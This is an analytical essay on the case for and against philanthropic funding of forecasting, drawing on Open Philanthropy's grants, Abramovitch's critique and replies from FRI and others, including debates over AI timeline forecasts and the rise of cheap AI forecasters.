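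Open Philanthropy welcomed the criticism but disputed several points. It said that grants appeared to surge in 2019 because multi-year grants were recorded in full at the start, and that the programme's budget had stayed at about $25m a year from 2017 to 2021. It also argued that a slow exit reassures grantees and future staff that the funder won't suddenly abandon them. The accounting explains the surge, but the steady budget also means that Open Philanthropy kept spending at the same rate for two years after its own comparison had turned against the programme. It didn't name anything it would change because of the review.

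Gooen, who had given feedback on drafts, said that the analysis hadn't much changed his view of Open Philanthropy. He also said such reviews are rare because many people in EA hope for money from Open Philanthropy, which makes it risky to criticise publicly, even though its staff had encouraged Sempere to publish. Sempere's own view changed most clearly. He had thought of Open Philanthropy as a highly intelligent agent to which he should probably defer, and now saw more internal politics and slower decisions. Open Philanthropy replied that it would be good if people trusted its decisions less.

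### How much evaluators disagree

Sempere soon gathered data on the noise he was worried about. For *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), he asked six researchers he thought highly of, including Gooen, Yagudin and Zhang, to value 15 pieces of research. These ranged from a comment on the EA Forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. An app showed each researcher two works at a time and asked how many times as valuable one was as the other. It chose the pairs so that nobody could rate A above B, B above C and C above A. Sempere then fixed one paper's value at 1 and worked out the others from the chains of comparisons that led to it. If one chain gave a work a value of 60, another gave 20 and a direct comparison gave 25, he took the geometric mean, about 31.

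The six researchers mostly agreed on how to rank the works but not on how much their values differed. Fin Moorhouse rated his top-ranked work about 126,000 times as valuable as his bottom-ranked one, while for Gavin Leech the ratio was about four trillion. Individual researchers also contradicted themselves. Yagudin's step-by-step comparisons implied that one work was 400 times as valuable as another, but when he compared the two directly, he said 33 times. Leech took particular care to be consistent and mostly was, but one of his ratios was 10 when calculated one way and 50,000 when calculated another.

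These disagreements are large, given Sempere's estimate that the participants would together influence several million dollars of grants. But each of them spent only an hour or two on the task, and some were unsure what "value" meant. Zhang said he had very little intuition about the impact of research unless he had thought about it deeply, because so much depends on particular events, such as whether a report led one funder to make a better decision. Leech defended the enormous ranges, arguing that a stub on a wiki might have 100,000 times fewer readers than a famous book, concern an issue 1,000 times less important and contain 1,000 times fewer new points. Those differences alone multiply to a factor of 100 billion. Multiplication can explain why values differ so much, but it also compounds errors, so if each of the three guesses is ten times too high, the answer is a thousand times too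 high.

Sempere was no longer confident that even the average of the six researchers' ratings came close to the truth. He had planned to treat such a group's ratings as a standard, let forecasters predict how the group would rate new projects, and fund projects based on those predictions. After seeing the results, he wanted to improve the ratings first. He and Leech both suggested letting the researchers discuss their largest disagreements and then rate the works again. Another commenter warned that people who share their views sometimes give more weight to each other's criticisms than to each other's praise, which can make funding more conservative. In response, Leech proposed keeping the ratings from before the discussion and perhaps using them to allocate some of the money.

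## Should donors pay for forecasting, including forecasting about AI?

Open Philanthropy made forecasting an official grant area in February 2024. Tereick (2024), in *New Grantmaking Program*, wrote that the programme's main goal was to improve high-stakes decisions. He ran it with one colleague. He wasn't yet sure which kinds of project were most promising, and expected to fund a variety.

The programme, by then called the Forecasting Fund, closed on 30 March 2026. Coefficient Giving, as the funder is now called, still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. It had planned to spend $8m to $10m on AI tools for forecasting and sound reasoning, but in February 2026 it added a notice to its *Request for Proposals* that the fund was winding down and would probably support fewer projects. It gave no reason in either the February notice or the closure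 notice, so the closure doesn't show that the funder had decided forecasting wasn't worth funding.

The largest grants in the funder's public records went to Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Philip Tetlock co-founded FRI, which collects forecasts from experts and superforecasters. Open Philanthropy lists five grants to Metaculus. Its *Forecasting Research Institute* records a first round of support for FRI. A second round is recorded in *Forecasting Research Institute* (2025) by Good Ventures, the foundation that provides much of Open Philanthropy's money. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute* (2024) records a smaller grant from the budget for AI risk.

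| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Developing the platform (three grants) | $11,250,000 |
| Metaculus | Tournaments (two grants) | $632,400 |
| FRI | Research and a new platform, over three years | $6,305,675 |
| FRI | Research and policy relevance, over three years from 2025 | $10,080,000 |
| FRI | Defining and forecasting tests for AI capabilities that should trigger precautions | $358,850 |

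QURI, where Sempere wrote the pathways post, relied on other donors. By June 2022 it had received over $650,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $200,000 from the Future Fund, according to the EA Forum's entry on the *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute*. QURI now only maintains its software. Metaculus (2026) still runs public tournaments, including an autumn cup with $5,000 in prizes, and compares AI forecasters with people. It also sells private versions of its platform and the services of professional forecasters.

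### Abramovitch's case for stopping

In April 2026, Marcus Abramovitch published *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, which he had kept in draft for three years. He had been the top-ranked user of the prediction market Manifold for about a year and had made mid-five figures on Polymarket, so he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful. But he also makes grants for animal welfare, which competes with forecasting for some donors' attention.

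Abramovitch estimates that EA donors have put nearly $100m into forecasting, and that the work has taken thousands of person-years. He thinks somebody should by now be able to point to a forecast that led to a demonstrably better decision. Donors to other causes can point to hundreds of millions of hens living outside cages, or to about 200,000 lives saved by the Against Malaria Foundation. He accepts that the early grants may have been reasonable bets on a small chance of a huge benefit, but he thinks donors who make such bets have to stop funding the ones that fail.

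Sempere also sees donors' spending as evidence that forecasts aren't valuable. If they were, he argues, donors would mostly pay teams to answer important questions. Instead they paid for platforms and tools, hoping somebody would find a use for them. He suspects the funding continued because forecasting is a fun game that suits people in EA and makes them feel they are improving the world's reasoning when they move a market from 57% to 53%.

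The $100m is a rough figure. Abramovitch took totals from the funder's spreadsheets, and he had to withdraw a claim that the Swift Centre, which makes forecasts for organisations, had received millions. The grants in the table add up to $28.6m, and one commenter put the Forecasting Fund's grants for 2025 alone at $15.9m. But the argument doesn't depend on the full $100m, since even $28.6m in grants ought to have changed some decisions.

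Abramovitch's comparison with hens and malaria nets is weaker. Another commenter objected that most of the forecasting money comes from donors who care mainly about AI and the long-term future and wouldn't otherwise have spent it on hens. For those donors, the alternative is something like AI safety research, whose results are also hard to see. Abramovitch does mention one alternative they would take seriously: AI legislation that has passed or nearly passed.

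### Influence that outsiders can't check

The longest reply came from Joshua Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, who is named in the tax filings summarised in Grantable's *Forecasting Research Institute*. He declared his interest, which is large because FRI depends on grants of the kind Abramovitch wants to end. He shares many of Abramovitch's concerns but thinks forecasting has achieved more than the public can see.

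Rosenberg's most important claim is that FRI informed AI companies' capability scaling policies, the rules a company uses to decide what safeguards a more capable model needs. A forecast could help with that decision. If forecasters expect a model to double the risk of a biological attack, and a particular safeguard to remove most of the increase, the company has a reason to require the safeguard before release. He also says FRI has advised senior US national security officials and informed research at American and British government agencies, though he can't share most of the details.

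Such secrecy is plausible, because companies and security agencies rarely publish the advice they get. But outsiders then have to rely on people whose jobs depend on forecasts being influential to tell them whether they are. Even a sincere adviser can mistake polite attention for influence, and Rosenberg's list includes presentations, conversations and interest from officials as well as decisions. A large funder could ask the decision-makers in confidence what they would have done without the forecasts. Their answers might justify a grant from Coefficient Giving, but they would give a small donor little evidence.

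Influence can also do harm. One critic replied to Rosenberg that the companies' policies are poor or ignored, and that FRI may have made them worse. In FRI's tournament on existential risk, superforecasters had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at less than 1%, which the critic considered absurdly low. Rosenberg answered that FRI's work with companies was mostly about biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tend to agree. That answers the objection about extinction, but both groups could still be wrong about biological and cyber risks.

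His best public example comes from the same tournament. The forecasters expected AI systems to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years. Their disagreements about the dangers of AI didn't stem from different expectations about those benchmarks, so high scores would not settle who was right. These findings partly inspired Open Philanthropy to invite proposals for better benchmarks. FRI was told that its results had played a role, and Open Philanthropy cited the tournament in its public call. So a forecast did influence a decision, and the causal chain is clear. However, Open Philanthropy was FRI's main funder and already keen on forecasting, and the benefit depends on whether the new benchmarks were any good.

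Rosenberg thinks the fair comparison is with think tanks and data projects such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are also spread thinly over many users. FRI does well by their usual measures, with citations in the International AI Safety Report, *The Economist* and reports by the research organisation RAND. But he says he has been disappointed by most attempts to evaluate such organisations. If nobody knows how much good think tanks do, the comparison gives donors little reason to fund FRI.

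He promised a fuller account of FRI's impact, of which there was no public sign by early December 2026.

### Paying for decisions instead of platforms

Many other commenters agreed with Abramovitch about where the money had gone but disagreed that donors should stop funding forecasting. A commenter from the Swift Centre thought forecasting had probably received too much money, most of it misallocated to platforms and research. He would spend a few hundred thousand dollars on keeping Metaculus and similar sites running as a public good and put the rest into helping decision-makers directly. He wrote that the Swift Centre was advising a British minister's team on a central policy and had worked with leading AI companies. The Swift Centre earns most of its income from such projects, so he was recommending the service his organisation sells. But its clients pay for that service, which is some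 evidence that they find it useful.

Another commenter, who forecasts for the Swift Centre and once worked for a prediction market, wanted smaller and stranger projects that would redesign how institutions make decisions. He argued that inventions such as democracy and the joint-stock company show how valuable a better method can be. These examples do show that, but a donor also needs some idea of how many proposed methods failed.

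Founders Pledge advises donors and has made many forecasting grants. One of its researchers, himself a superforecaster, thought further work to make forecasts more precise was probably not worthwhile, because no important institution would act differently on a 65% forecast than on a 63% one. When he investigated a grant to start a forecasting practice at a security think tank, almost everyone he interviewed saw good forecasts as a side effect. They valued having to write useful questions, bring disagreements into the open and set down estimates they could later revise.

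If that is right, forecasting might provide much of its benefit even if nobody reads the forecasts, which would avoid the problem of unwilling users. But donors should then compare forecasting with other ways of structuring an argument, such as a written debate or a checklist, and they could no longer treat accurate probabilities as the main evidence that their money is well spent.

Coefficient Giving had moved in a similar direction before it closed the fund. In its call for AI tools, it wanted "action-guiding" forecasts. It noted that most people have no clear reason to act differently if a candidate's chance of winning an election rises from 45% to 60%, whereas a conditional forecast is more likely to be relevant to a decision. *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, a post by a practitioner who had struggled to get continued funding for such work, adds that EA organisations themselves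 rarely use forecasts in their own decisions. If the most sympathetic users rarely use forecasts, donors have reason to doubt that another platform will persuade a government department to use them.

People also disagreed about how long to wait before judging the work. The Founders Pledge researcher thought it was far too early to know whether it had been useful. FRI is a little over three years old, and the separate forecasting programme lasted only two years. Yet companies have tried prediction markets for decades, and Metaculus has run for more than ten years. Impatience with platforms therefore seems fair, but the attempts to work directly with officials and AI companies are recent enough to deserve more time, provided somebody measures the results.

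Eva Vivalt, an economist, gave a modest example of a forecast that does change a decision. Before running an experiment, researchers must choose how many people to include, and the number they need falls with the square of the effect they expect. If forecasters expect a programme to raise school attendance by four percentage points instead of two, the researchers need only a quarter as many participants. Vivalt says she would never run an experiment without such forecasts.

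She also answered Abramovitch's suggestion of simply asking three smart people. She wrote that averaging even five forecasts brings much of the benefit of a crowd, and that in her own data averaging cut the mean squared error by about 60%. Further adjustments removed about 60% of the remainder, leaving roughly 16% of the original error. Researchers had to study forecasting to learn this. Grantable lists Vivalt as an unpaid director of FRI.

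Vivalt was planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions. In such a trial, researchers give forecasts to a randomly chosen group of decision-makers and compare their choices with those of the rest. In another comment she said she was already working on it, but by early December 2026 there was no public sign that it had started. A trial would avoid the problems of both secrecy and self-interest, although showing that forecasts changed decisions is easier than showing that they improved them.

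Sempere also had a stake in this. In his April 2026 newsletter, he said that a grant related to the newsletter would not be renewed, and that he therefore felt a bit freer to speak about the funder. Losing the grant could make him harsher on the programme, and hoping for renewal could have made him gentler before. But his doubts about whether forecasts inform decisions began years before he lost the grant.

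### Does forecasting find talented people?

Donors could still get their money's worth if tournaments find people who go on to do valuable work, which is the other main route to impact in Sempere's diagram. One defender of funding gave some examples. Joel Becker, once the top trader on Manifold, later joined the AI evaluator METR and worked on its studies of how much AI speeds up programmers. Eli Lifland helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. Peter Wildeford started Rethink Priorities.

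Abramovitch guessed that this was just selection. Clever people who are interested in the future tend to enjoy forecasting and to do well at other things, so they might have had the same careers without a leaderboard. To show that forecasting helped, you would need cases where someone got an opportunity because of their scores.

A lawyer who was among the best forecasters on Metaculus offered his own case as an example. He wrote that without forecasting he could not have got involved with Epoch AI, a research organisation for which he co-wrote a report on how fast robot production could grow. Abramovitch objected that this was a forecasting job, but the lawyer replied that most of the report was research and data collection. His case is better evidence than the three famous names, because he had no relevant credentials and can say what would have happened otherwise, but it is only one case.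 The hedge fund Bridgewater has run a contest on Metaculus for three years and reportedly contacts the top contestants, which suggests at least one employer finds the rankings informative.

Abramovitch conceded that forecasting is an acceptable way to find talent but said that few people had used it for that. Finding talent this way costs much less than $11m of platform development, since an employer needs only a decent set of questions and a list of scores. It may soon work less well, because once AI systems forecast as well as the best people, a high score in an open online tournament may only show that the entrant had a good AI system.

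### Which AI forecasts to act on

Forecasts about AI seem the most likely to matter, because donors, officials and young researchers already plan around them. Commenters cited *AI 2027* as proof that forecasting can change what people think and do. It is a long, reasoned scenario by a small team that included experienced forecasters, so it is a stronger argument for funding such teams than for funding platforms. But people who change careers because of a forecast benefit only if the forecast is roughly right.

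Rosenberg admitted that he had been underwhelmed by the accuracy of both experts and superforecasters on AI. They often underestimate progress on benchmarks, but not on every kind of question, so a reader can't just make all their dates earlier. FRI has usefully documented this error, but Rosenberg acknowledged that knowing whom to trust would be much more helpful.

The choice matters a great deal. In April and May 2026, FRI asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, gives the results. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. In November, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Its authors all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers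 would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down, and they gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

These are different milestones. AI could replace AI researchers years before it mastered every office job, and a single occupation that AI was slow to master would delay the panel's date. But beating top experts at virtually all tasks is harder in most respects than beating 90th-percentile professionals, and the AI Futures Project puts that harder milestone about twenty years earlier. The definitions therefore can't explain most of the gap. Some of it may come from the six months between the two forecasts, during which AI progressed quickly.

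A donor might be deciding whether to fund a six-year programme to train AI safety researchers. If the panel is right, the graduates will have many years to be useful, but if the AI Futures Project is right, the money should go to people who can start work now. The panel's members belong to groups that have tended to underestimate AI, so the donor should probably plan for earlier dates than theirs, though that tendency alone doesn't justify planning for 2027.

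Track records have not yet settled such disputes. The organiser of two yearly surveys of AI forecasts commented on the LessWrong copy of Abramovitch's post, *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. The organiser wrote that people who expected powerful AI before 2030 had scored about as well as people who expected it later, but warned against reading much into so few questions. The organiser was also unsure how much good the surveys had done. The decision to run the 2026 survey was borderline, even though setting it up took the organiser only 18 hours and the other helpers perhaps 20 to 60 hours between them. FRI hopes to identify the best AI forecasters through its own long-running panel, but it has little time left to do so if the shorter timelines are correct.

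### Forecasts for eight dollars

Until recently, forecasters' time was one of the main costs of forecasting. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) tried an AI system from the company FutureSearch, which had offered him a trial. He asked for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, and gave a forecast of 7%, citing 212 sources. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10% depending on the wording. Nobody will know until 2040 whether any of them was close, but the forecast was cheap. Sempere once assumed that good forecasts on a top question were worth $2,000 a year, and a donor could buy a new $8 forecast every working day for that amount.

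AI forecasts are also about as accurate as those of good professionals. In Metaculus's latest comparison, published in December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026), a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. That is a statistical tie, because if the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The quality of AI forecasts still varies a lot, though. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points per question behind the professionals, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

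The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) own benchmark supports the same conclusion. In July, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* rated several AI systems level with superforecasters, though FRI had last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and had to extrapolate. A critique, *The copier line*, compared 527 entrants with the market prices the benchmark gave them and found none that demonstrably did better. So an AI forecast may add little where a good market already exists. It should be worth more on the narrow questions organisations face, which usually have no market.

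Rosenberg expects AI to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper. Officials could then upload confidential documents, ask the exact question they care about and get the reasoning along with the number. AI systems could also answer thousands of conditional questions about which policies would help, a task that would bore human forecasters. This would address Lifland's complaint that crowds skim important questions and explain little. It also weakens the case for paying to maintain large crowds of human forecasters.

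It does less to help when people don't want to listen. A commenter who has sold forecasting software since 2006 wrote that his two companies had worked with more than 150 businesses, agencies and think tanks. He said customers cancelled because too few employees took part or because leaders ignored the results, never because the predictions were inaccurate. He has an obvious interest in blaming his customers' politics rather than his product, but his account fits what happened at Google and Hewlett-Packard. AI forecasters remove the need for employees to take part, but a manager can still ignore an $8 forecast.

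Vivalt hopes that AI systems will use forecasts in their own work even if people don't. Abramovitch responds to hopes of this kind by arguing that such systems could also make the forecasts, so donors can wait. That is a good argument against funding general-purpose forecasting bots, which companies already sell. It is less convincing for public questions, such as whether a safeguard would reduce the risk of an engineered pandemic, because no single customer gains enough from the answer to pay for careful work.
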